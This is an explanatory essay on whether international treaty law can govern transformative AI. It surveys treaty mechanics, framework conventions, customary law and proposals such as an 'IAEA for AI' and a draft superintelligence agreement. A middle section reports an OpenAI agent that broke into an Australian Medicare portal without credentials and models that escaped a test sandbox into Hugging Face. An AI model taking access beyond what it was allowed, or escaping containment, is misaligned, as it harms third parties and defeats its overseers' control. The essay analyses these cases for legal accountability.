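# Does Transformative AI Break with Past Treaty Practice?

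## What a treaty is and what would count as a break with past practice

International AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and institutions through which states try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. The field is new, but states have made treaties on dangerous and useful technologies for more than a century, including poison gas, aircraft, nuclear material and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Lawyers, officials and AI researchers disagree about whether this treaty practice can cope with very advanced AI. Some see AI as one more technology of this kind, while others think it is different because of who builds it, how fast it changes or how hard it would be to inspect. The dispute is hard to judge without knowing how treaties ordinarily work, since ordinary practice is looser in some places and more rigid in others than outsiders tend to assume.

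### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that contains the main rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". States call their treaties conventions, covenants, charters, protocols or agreements, but an agreement's status as a treaty depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a handbook from 1999, classes the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong as a treaty and the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment as only a statement of aspirations.

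States negotiate the text of a treaty and then adopt it. Adoption fixes the wording but does not yet require any state to follow the treaty. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Elsewhere, every state that helped draft the text has to agree.

Many disarmament bodies instead decide by consensus, which means that a single objecting state can block a decision. The advantage is that powerful states keep taking part, since nobody can outvote them on their own weapons. The drawback is that the body can move only as fast as its least willing member allows. That member's veto applies only within the forum, however, and the law of treaties does not prevent the other states from meeting elsewhere and adopting the same text without it.

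Signature comes next. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not make a state a party, though newspapers often overrate this step. By signing, a state shows that it is willing to continue the process, as the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. The glossary is published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A signatory is also legally obliged not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join.

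A state agrees to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. Between signing and ratifying, the government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state may also attach a reservation, which exempts it from particular clauses, but only if the treaty allows this and the exemption does not defeat the treaty's purpose.

Even then the treaty may bind no one for years. It enters into force when it meets its own conditions, usually a set number of ratifications. Some treaties also require ratification by particular kinds of state. Such a clause would be attractive in an AI treaty because early joiners would not be bound until the states with the largest AI industries had also joined. But any of those states could then keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it.

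The United Nations convention is a fair example of the delays. A conference adopted it on 22 May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980, ten years and eight months later. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the United Nations Treaty Collection published its guide thirteen years later. States can avoid this delay by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications.

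Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. States outside the treaty have no obligations under it unless they accept them in writing. Any AI treaty would have this limit, because it would not restrict which systems a state that stays out could train.

Changing a treaty takes about as much work as making one. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so two versions of the treaty can be in force at once. A party that wants to leave usually follows the treaty's withdrawal clause. If there is no such clause, a party generally cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then it must give twelve months' notice.

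A state may also leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but this exception is very narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. If the negotiators of an AI treaty knew that the technology was changing quickly, the parties would struggle to claim later that they had not foreseen the change.

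### Treaties that are meant to grow

States have partly addressed this rigidity with the framework convention, which they developed only after the law of treaties took its modern shape in 1969. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe it as regulation in two steps. States first agree on a treaty with loosely specified duties, then fill in the details through later treaties called protocols. The parent treaty normally sets out aims, imposes broad duties that are binding from the start, however vague, and creates standing bodies, such as a regular conference of the parties, to continue the negotiation. Some framework conventions are hybrids. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, has detailed rules on transport, where states already agreed, but left liability to a later protocol.

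A framework convention does not guarantee that detailed rules will follow quickly. The ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol entered into force about four months apart, but the climate convention's first protocol, Kyoto, entered into force eleven years after the convention itself. Villalobos and Maas doubt that the world can safely rely on vague duties for long when the risk from AI may be more immediate than climate change.

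### Law without a treaty, and agreements without law

Binding international law can also arise without a written text. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, describes customary law in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* as unwritten law that derives from practice accepted as law. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), which reproduces the Commission's conclusions, requires separate evidence that states generally behave in a certain way and that they do so out of a sense of legal right or obligation. The practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for any particular time.

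In principle, custom could form faster than a treaty. But only the conduct of states, and sometimes of international organisations, can create a customary rule. What companies do is at most useful context, even though they build most AI. A state that objects openly and persistently while a rule is forming is also not bound by it for as long as it keeps objecting.

A treaty may write down a customary rule that already exists, complete one that is emerging, or start a practice that other states take up as law. In each case, the rule can bind states that never joined the treaty. A General Assembly resolution cannot do this by itself, but it can be evidence of a customary rule or help one develop.

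Finally, states often sign documents they do not intend to be binding, such as declarations, pledges, codes of conduct and some memoranda. The distinction between these documents and treaties is still being studied. According to a concept note for AALCO's *Webinar on Non-legally binding international agreements* (AALCO is an Asian-African organisation for legal consultation), the International Law Commission added the topic to its programme on 4 August 2023.

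Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented a provisional definition on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee. It covers written agreements between states or international organisations that do not, as such, create rights or obligations or have other binding effects under international law. The committee avoided the word "parties" and used "participants" instead. Such an agreement may still have binding effects under a country's domestic law, and some members of the committee noted that it can help to show how states interpret an existing treaty.

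The committee deliberately kept private entities out of the definition, so a company's safety pledge to a government falls outside even this loose category of international agreement. This is awkward for AI, because corporate laboratories design almost all of the most powerful models (Baker, 2024, *International law and advanced AI*).

### Transformative AI, superintelligence and frontier AI

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, popularised the term in 2016. The definition does not specify how the systems work, how many there are or whether any of them thinks like a person.

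Governments now also use the terms "superintelligence" and "frontier AI", which differ in meaning from "transformative AI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the word for an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field. AI could be transformative well short of that, for instance if merely competent systems took over most office work. At the first AI safety summit, in 2023, the British government used "frontier AI" for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, so models lose the label as more capable ones appear.

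"Transformative" is a poor legal trigger for a treaty, because the effects that make AI transformative arrive after the rule would have had to apply. Baker expects that controls on development would instead need a threshold based on size or anticipated capability, and a way to update it as the technology advances.

The worrying part is how often an AI treaty would need updating. In July 2024 Baker wrote that AI agents able to make and carry out long-term plans might soon proliferate. That same month Google DeepMind's best system came one point short of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school students. A year later experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold, and companies were already selling agents that write and run software with little supervision. These results date from 2024 and 2025, so they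 do not show the limit of what systems can do in late 2026. A treaty that took as long to enter into force as the 1969 convention would have to remain adequate through ten years of similar change.

### Five tests for a break

"Does AI break with past treaty practice?" combines several questions, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones. It helps to apply five tests to any proposed measure.

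1. Are the rules new? Human rights law and the law of armed conflict already limit some uses of AI, as Baker points out, and a treaty that listed forbidden uses would mostly make those limits more specific. A duty to obtain other states' approval before training an advanced system, which Baker also considers, would be much harder to derive from existing law.

2. Is the form of instrument new? Treaties, protocols and non-binding declarations are all familiar. Novelty wears off here, too: the framework convention was once an innovation and is now standard equipment.

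3. Does the measure bind anyone other than states? Treaties usually reach companies indirectly, in that a state promises to pass a law and the law binds the company. A treaty could instead place duties directly on AI companies. Baker calls this less common, and thinks that the main responsibility for enforcement would probably still fall on states.

4. Do states check compliance in a new way? Under the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, states without such weapons accept inspections of their nuclear material. For AI the nearest equivalent may be compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. States can count chips, track them and withhold them, and this resembles older controls on physical goods. Monitoring what an individual chip is doing, which Baker thinks may become possible, would be a larger departure.

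5. Is there less time than treaties have needed? More than ten years passed between the first United Nations discussions on supervising nuclear material and the completed statute of the IAEA. Baker judges that states will probably not have that long with AI. Of the five, this is the test on which the answer depends most on forecasts.

A measure can break with past practice on one test and not on another. When states added a ban on blinding lasers to an existing convention in 1995, the specific prohibition was new, but it took the form of an ordinary protocol and bound only states. If a similar protocol banned an autonomous drone and obliged each party to let foreign inspectors examine the targeting software, its form and parties would still be conventional, but the method of checking would have little precedent. A treaty lawyer could reasonably call this protocol continuous with past practice,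 while an engineer who had to carry out the inspection could reasonably call it a break.

There are four competing views on whether AI meets these tests. The first is that existing international law already covers advanced AI, because its rules apply to conduct whatever technology is involved and because states already have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable steps to stop anyone from using their territory to harm other states. The second is that AI needs new treaties, but negotiators can base them on models that have worked for other technologies. The third is that no usable precedent exists, because advanced AI differs too much from anything states have regulated before in its pace, its private ownership and the difficulty of inspecting it. The fourth is that treaty-making was already changing before AI, as states turned to informal and non-binding agreements,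 so much of what looks like a break caused by AI is an older trend.

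## The view that existing international law already covers advanced AI

Most rules of international law concern what a state does rather than the tools it uses. A state that deliberately attacks a hospital breaks the same rule whether it uses artillery, a guided missile or a drone that selects its own targets. Lawyers call this principle technology neutrality. Those who apply it to AI conclude that a state cannot escape a duty by handing the work to a machine that did not exist when the duty arose.

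If each invention needed its own law before any rule applied to it, every new technology would begin with a lawless period, and the states that built it first would gain the most from dragging out the negotiations. General rules of international law are already in force, and many are customary, so they bind even states that would never join an AI treaty.

### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

The leading authority for technology neutrality is an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the court, which is the UN's principal court, whether international law permits the threat or use of these weapons in any circumstance. The opinion does not bind states, but it carries considerable weight with lawyers.

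The International Court of Justice started with the UN Charter, which bans the use of force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The Charter does not mention particular weapons, and the Court concluded that these provisions cover any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed". A state that defends itself must keep its response necessary and proportionate, and must report it to the Security Council immediately, whatever weapons it uses.

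The law of war was harder to apply to nuclear weapons, because most of its principles are older than the atomic bomb and the diplomatic conferences that updated it in 1949 and the 1970s had left nuclear weapons aside. The Court accepted that these weapons differ from conventional arms in kind as well as in scale, but held that the old principles govern all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". Russia, Britain and the United States made this ruling easier, since they had all told the Court that the law of war applied to their nuclear arsenals.

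The rest of the opinion gives less support to the extension view. Hardly anyone disputed that the existing rules applied to nuclear weapons, but the Court could not work out what they required in the situation that mattered most. It said that it had to take account of the weapons' unique characteristics, such as destructive power that nobody can contain in space or time. By eleven votes to three, it found no comprehensive ban on their use. It then held, by seven votes to seven with the president's casting vote, that using them would generally break the law of war, but that it could not say whether this was true for a state acting in self-defence when its survival was at stake.

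The Court also observed that weapons become illegal because states prohibit them, not because states have failed to authorise them. By the same logic, an AI system that no treaty mentions is lawful until someone uses it in a way that breaks a general rule. The Court's reasoning is the best authority for extending old law to new technology, but the Court also accepted that states sometimes have to add to that law. It said that new means of combat, such as dum-dum bullets and asphyxiating gases, had "rendered necessary some specific prohibitions", without casting doubt on the older principles.

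### Applying the same reasoning to AI

Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* applies the Court's reasoning to AI, though it does not treat AI as a weapon. It argues that international law applies whenever a rule is relevant to the behaviour in question, and that lawyers can adapt old rules to new facts through what it calls "evolutionary interpretation". A state that uses AI to manipulate another country's election, for instance, is still bound by the long-standing duty not to intervene in other states' affairs. Human rights law likewise applies when a government denies someone a fair hearing, whether software or an official produced the decision.

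The article also gives a reason to be wary of a new treaty. Negotiators who need consensus may settle for standards weaker than those that already bind their states. A government could then argue that the weaker AI treaty, rather than existing law, defines its duties.

Agreement is widest on military AI. Antonio Coco, an international lawyer, reports in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) that the prevailing consensus among states is that the UN Charter and the law of war govern military AI throughout its life cycle. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain and take precautions before attacking, whether a person or a machine carries out the attack. The United States has gone further and argued that the existing law of war is sufficient for autonomous weapons. Coco is more cautious,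 because applying the same rules to people and machines does not by itself solve the problem of a system that behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge in advance whether the attack will be lawful.

These rules mainly restrain states, not AI companies. Just Security describes companies as having a social responsibility to respect human rights, which is much weaker than a treaty obligation. The extension view therefore depends most on due diligence, which reaches private actors through the state they operate from. Under the environmental version of this duty in the 1996 opinion, states must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states. Whether a similar duty covers what an AI laboratory's software does abroad is much less settled.

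### Every vehicle shall have a driver

Road traffic law shows how existing treaties can be extended to a new technology. The Geneva convention of 1949 and the Vienna convention of 1968 both require every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The same clauses cover people guiding animals, which suggests the drafters were not thinking of automated driving. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020), Bryant Walker Smith counted 133 states bound by at least one of the conventions and 47 bound by both, and described three ways governments had interpreted the driver requirement.

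1. A driver is a human who can steer, brake and accelerate. At least some automated vehicles have no such driver, so they do not comply.

2. A driver can also be a human who controls the vehicle strategically, for example by choosing the destination or telling it to stop. Every automated vehicle can have a driver in this sense.

3. The conventions do not contemplate automated driving, so the requirement does not apply to it.

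Smith adds his own suggestion that the company could be the driver. The developer of an automated driving system will probably keep supervising and updating it and maintaining its data, so the company could be said to act through its vehicles.

Technology neutrality does not settle which interpretation of a rule is right. Lawyers can apply the same old rule to a new machine and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is legal.

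States that preferred the first interpretation wanted to amend the 1968 convention, which its parties can do without each of them actively accepting the change. The 1949 convention was harder to amend because two-thirds of its parties must accept a change, and no amendment had ever succeeded. Amending only the 1968 convention would have suggested that automated vehicles needed an exemption, and therefore that the 1949 convention, which had nearly identical wording and no exemption, forbade them. A state in both treaties might have had to argue that the same car had a driver under one and no driver under the other.

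The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body that administers both conventions, worked around this in stages. A 2016 amendment to the 1968 convention deemed driver-assistance systems consistent with the driver's duty to stay in control if they met the technical conditions it listed. In 2018 the forum adopted by consensus a non-binding resolution recommending, among other things, that automated vehicles obey traffic rules. Some governments took the resolution as confirmation that the conventions already allowed automated driving, and others as a first step towards an amendment.

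By the time Smith wrote, the forum had also drafted a provision that the driver requirement "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated system. The system must comply with national technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and national law on how it operates. The provision has effect only in the territory of the state whose rules apply. The parties later adopted it, and it entered into force in July 2022 as Article 34 bis of the 1968 convention.

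The word "deemed" made the amendment acceptable to everyone. Governments that held the first interpretation could read it as changing the law, while the others could read it as confirming what the law had always been and go on reading the 1949 convention as before. Smith regards this ambiguity as deliberate, and as useful because it moved the discussion from whether automated vehicles are legal to what would make them reasonably safe.

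This is a success for extension, but it was slow. Automated driving had been on the forum's agenda since 2001, so the states took about two decades to deal with one sentence about drivers. They also shared the goal of getting the vehicles onto the road, which made a permissive interpretation easier to agree on than a restrictive one would be for a technology some governments are racing to build.

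### The Medicare portal incident

A harder test came in June 2026, when an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a model that can act through tools such as a web browser. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in Australia's parliament.

OpenAI's internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, it was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare,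 the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, the company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained about the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI explained that its models "took actions we did not intend".

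The legal analysis below applies general rules to these reported facts. It does not represent the findings of a court or of either government, and new facts could change it.

The act is probably not attributable to the United States. DFAT's *Australia's OEWG non-paper*, the Australian foreign ministry's submission to a UN working group on cyber security, applies the customary rules on state responsibility to cyber operations. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility reflect much of this custom. Under the articles, an act belongs to a state mainly if one of its organs carried it out, if a body exercising governmental authority did so, if someone acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the act as its own. The agent was working for a private company in an internal test, and the press accounts mention no American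 agency that gave it instructions. Washington's general power to regulate OpenAI does not amount to control over a particular intrusion.

The answer would be very different if an American intelligence agency had run the same agent, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions. Pleading that the agency had not intended the break-in would be little use. DFAT gives a similar example, in which one state's defence department disables another state's tax office. Attribution fails in the Medicare case because OpenAI is private, and it would fail in the same way if a human employee had done the hacking. This supports the view that the law is technology-neutral, but it does little to help Australia.

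Even if a state ran an intrusion of this kind, whether it broke international law would be open to argument. According to Lawfare, Britain has declined since 2018 to accept that respect for sovereignty is a separate binding rule in cyberspace, and relies instead on the ban on intervention. Intervention normally requires coercion, and an agent looking for statistics on skin medicines is not coercing anyone. Many other states treat sovereignty as a binding rule, and under that rule entering a government server without permission could be unlawful even if it does no damage.

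**Did the United States owe Australia a duty of due diligence, and did it breach that duty?** The International Court of Justice gave the classic statement of this duty in its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, which held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace, and the United States has been among the doubters. Even if it does, Australia would have to show that the intrusion infringed one of its rights or did sufficiently serious harm. That would be difficult because the portal held only aggregate statistics and the agent apparently damaged nothing.

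A bigger obstacle is showing that the American government knew of the breach. OpenAI seems to have recorded it only in August, and none of the accounts suggests that the government knew earlier. There was also no obvious warning, since the first widely reported case of this type came in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

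The United States had the means to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an American export-control directive that required another developer, Anthropic, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled the models for all customers. A government that can do this can presumably require a company to keep its test agents away from other countries' servers. But due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps given what it knew or should have known, so the case for a breach in June 2026 is weak. It would be considerably stronger for a similar intrusion now, after Australia's complaint and a summer of such incidents.

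None of the obvious candidate treaties required notification. The Charter's reporting duty covers states that use force in self-defence. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, to which both countries belong, obliges its parties to criminalise intentional unauthorised access and to help each other investigate it. It allows governments to volunteer information to each other but does not require them to. Some lawyers would derive a duty to warn from due diligence, but that duty would fall on the American government and would apply only if it knew about the breach. The AI-incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 came too late and does not include Australia.

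Australia therefore has a strong grievance but a weak claim under international law. Its government has looked mainly to domestic law. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a taskforce will consider whether the agent's actions involved a criminal offence and whether the country's laws are "fit for purpose".

### What general rules leave open

Critics of the extension view can accept nearly all of this analysis and use it as their main evidence. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would have needed to know which tests an agent must pass before it may use the open internet, and how capable a model must be before those tests become compulsory. To handle the breach properly afterwards, it would have needed a deadline for reporting it. A general duty to take reasonable steps specifies none of these. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about four weeks after documenting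 the breach, and told ITPro that it had been validating and investigating the facts. It later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Four weeks does seem too long, but no international rule sets a deadline.

Lawyers sympathetic to extending existing law to AI recognize that it may be inadequate in places. Just Security lists, among the questions states should answer before deciding on a treaty, whether existing law leaves gaps and whether it needs more "granularity". Disagreement remains even in cyber law, where states have spent years working out how old rules apply. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* describes a workshop whose participants thought that AI makes cyber operations more evasive, larger in scale and open to more actors, but disagreed on whether this creates new challenges for the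 legal framework.

Defenders of this view reply that general rules always seem to lack content until someone applies them. The driver clauses gave no guidance on software either, until the Global Forum attached conditions to them and left the technical detail to national regulators. National law can fill in the detail for AI agents too, and some of it already applies. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's note on the Hugging Face case, finds that an organisation has the same duty to report a breach of its own systems whether the intruder is a person or an agent. The law is less clear on what the company behind the agent is liable for.

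American law professors interviewed for The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* expect negligence claims to succeed more easily than criminal charges. One of them, Ryan Calo, says a company will find it harder to call a rogue AI cyberattack unforeseeable now that such attacks have begun to happen. Parliaments can act faster than treaty conferences. Information Age reports that the Australian government expects to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. If enough countries passed similar laws, lawyers could cite them as evidence of what counts as reasonable steps, which would make the international duty more definite without a new treaty.

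This reply works better for reporting and compensation than for testing. Australia can order companies that operate there to report breaches promptly, and its courts can award damages. It has far less power over how a laboratory in California tests a model before anyone outside the company knows about it. Only the United States can readily set rules for that testing, and due diligence gives it wide discretion over how strict to make them. Automated driving raised this difficulty less because each country could decide what to allow on its own roads, whereas an agent on the internet can reach a country whose regulators never approved it.

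Someone must also have the authority to interpret the law. The road traffic conventions have a standing forum where governments can negotiate until they agree on wording. But if Australia and the United States disagreed about what due diligence requires of an AI developer, the International Court of Justice could decide the dispute only if both consented.

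## The view that AI needs new treaties built on old models

A treaty could fill two of the gaps that hurt Australia after the Medicare breach by setting a deadline for reporting AI incidents and giving some body the authority to say what the rules require. Supporters of new treaties accept that existing law applies to AI but find it too general to do either. They want new rules placed in the kinds of institution that states already use for nuclear material, aircraft and the climate. On the five tests, they expect the rules to break with past practice but the form of instrument to stay the same.

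### Seven kinds of institution

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models by what each body would do.

| What the institution does | Usual example | Main criticism for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Builds scientific consensus | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Almost two decades of joint assessments came before the climate panel, and researchers agree less about AI's risks |
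| Builds political consensus and sets norms | The climate convention's conferences of the parties; the G7 and G20 | Broad forums are slow and settle for the least that everyone will accept |
| Coordinates national regulation | The International Civil Aviation Organization | It may not update standards quickly enough or persuade states to adopt them |
| Enforces standards or restrictions | The IAEA | Inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems the way they safeguard nuclear material |
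| Keeps stability and responds to emergencies | The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and finance ministries | Reacting after a dangerous system is already in use may be too late |
| Runs joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | It could draw safety researchers away from the companies and leak powerful models |
| Shares benefits and access | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | It could spread technology that is also useful for doing harm |

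Proposals for enforcement are especially common, and many amount to "an IAEA for AI", though the bodies they describe differ greatly. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have proposed an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Turchin and others describe an agency that would function as a world government for containing AI.

Trager and others propose an organisation that would certify countries that regulate their own AI companies to an agreed standard. Countries without a certificate would face trade barriers, as would those whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Because governments would check their own companies, the plan would largely do without international inspectors, and companies would risk exposing fewer trade secrets.

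*International AI Institutions* also points to precedents that writers on AI rarely use. One is the IAEA's 1986 convention on early notification of a nuclear accident, which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires governments to warn other countries about accidents whose radiation may reach them. A similar convention on AI incidents would have helped Australia in the Medicare case only if the US government had also required OpenAI to report such breaches to it.

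### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty, which makes it easier to judge how much of an AI treaty can come from older ones. The draft has fifteen articles, and the paper lists precedents for nearly all of them. The treaty would halt the development of more capable general AI everywhere, possibly for decades, under the leadership of the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods.

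Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. They also acknowledge that an older treaty shows that states have managed something similar, but not that the same thing would work for AI.

Article I commits each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The authors cite the first article of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nuclear-armed states promise not to give their weapons to others or help others make them. They acknowledge that Article I goes further, since it would also require parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop development in countries outside the agreement.

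Supporters of this view cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a technology in advance. But that protocol bans using and transferring the lasers, not testing them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because its first article bans developing chemical weapons as well as using them, and nearly every state has joined the convention.

Even that precedent is only a partial fit, because people who develop chemical weapons intend to make weapons, whereas the companies that might build superintelligence intend to make a product. The draft therefore requires the parties to assume that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

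Article IV sets those limits by banning training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and there are good precedents for such a cap. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union capped their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. States have also accepted caps below what they already had, as the draft would require. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required each superpower to phase out more than four thousand warheads.

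Computation is a less reliable unit for a treaty limit than the kiloton. A kiloton is a fixed measure of the explosive force that people feared, while computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They also report that the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a cap set in November 2025 would have to be a third as high a year later to have the same effect, and less than one two-hundredth as high after five years. Under the draft agreement, the head of a technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's governing council approved it.

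The older caps also applied to weapons that governments owned, while this one would apply mainly to companies. Earlier treaties have led to rules for companies too, though. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make private firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended its Clean Air Act after ratifying the Montreal Protocol.

An old arrangement would also be useful for Taiwan. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate joining an AI treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, yet it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States. The paper proposes copying this arrangement for AI.

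### Where the draft's precedents run out

The research ban in Article VIII has much weaker support. Parties would have to restrict work on more efficient AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. They could not fund, host, teach or publish research that the technical body classed as prohibited.

Scher and colleagues cite no treaty for this and rely largely on national secrecy laws, especially the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. That law protected American weapons research from foreign rivals while it continued, whereas the draft is meant to stop the research it covers in every country. Their wartime examples are even weaker precedents, since American and British teams hunted for German nuclear scientists, and the United States later hired German rocket engineers,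 largely to gain their expertise for themselves.

The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is a closer precedent. Scientists there agreed to rule out certain especially dangerous experiments, but their guidelines were voluntary and did not bind any state. Treaties have occasionally banned a scientific procedure, as a 1998 Council of Europe protocol did with the cloning of human beings. That ban did not affect a large industry, whereas the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers by the authors' estimate.

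Article XII, on "protective actions", has an even weaker legal basis. As a last resort, a party could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware if it had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, even in a country that had never joined. The other parties would agree not to regard this as aggression. The authors cite the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and past actions against Iran and Iraq, including UN sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025.

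The Security Council authorised the sanctions, but not Stuxnet or the 2025 strikes. Those attacks show that states sometimes attack a weapons programme they fear, not that the law allows it. The Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would extend this to an imminent attack, but a training run in another country is hard to fit into either category. The parties could perhaps consent to such measures among themselves, but they could not sign away the rights of a state that had not joined, and the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty.

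Leaving the agreement would also be unusually hard. Article XV lets a country withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms control. But it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it would remain exposed to protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

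The articles with strong precedents depend on those with weak ones. Without the research ban, more efficient training methods would steadily weaken the cap. The draft's inspections, which borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, could expose a party that cheated in secret but could not stop a state that built superintelligence openly. A critic can fairly conclude that the draft follows past treaties except in the parts that would decide whether it works. Its supporters can answer that every new kind of arms treaty once contained clauses without precedent.

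### A framework convention or a small agency

Other supporters of new treaties ask for much less. One option is the framework convention that Villalobos and Maas describe. Whitfield's version, modeled on the UN climate convention, would be followed by a protocol containing the first enforceable rules on AI. Whitfield would also add an authority to inspect military AI in particular, a parliamentary assembly to supervise the work and an expert panel to advise on it.

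This approach lets governments start before they agree on which capabilities are dangerous, but the protocol could take years, as Kyoto did. The plan differs from the superintelligence draft partly in sequence, since Scher and colleagues also propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement. The two proposals differ more on how long the early stages can safely last.

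Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, has sketched a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. As *International AI Institutions* summarises it, the agency would have a limited agenda and graduated enforcement. Its main red line would be the weaponisation of AI. Chesterman uses that term narrowly for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and more broadly for systems that pose a real risk of being impossible to control or contain.

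The agency would draw up safety standards, share information about "rogue" AI and give early notice of emergencies. It would also develop the forensic skills to trace a rogue system to whoever was responsible. Chesterman suggests copying the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees operations continuously, rather than relying on an annual conference of all members.

These are ordinary jobs for an international organisation, and several of them could have helped Australia in 2026. The red line would be harder to apply. After the Hugging Face break-in, a strict reader could say that OpenAI's agents had already shown a "real risk" of escaping containment, while a lenient reader could blame a badly secured test. Chesterman's agency would need the authority to choose between these readings. Since its choice could stop a company from developing its main product, the agency would no longer be very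 modest.

### The Call for Control

A group of governments publicly supported the idea of a new international AI institution on 21 September 2026, when Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement at UN headquarters in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warned that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

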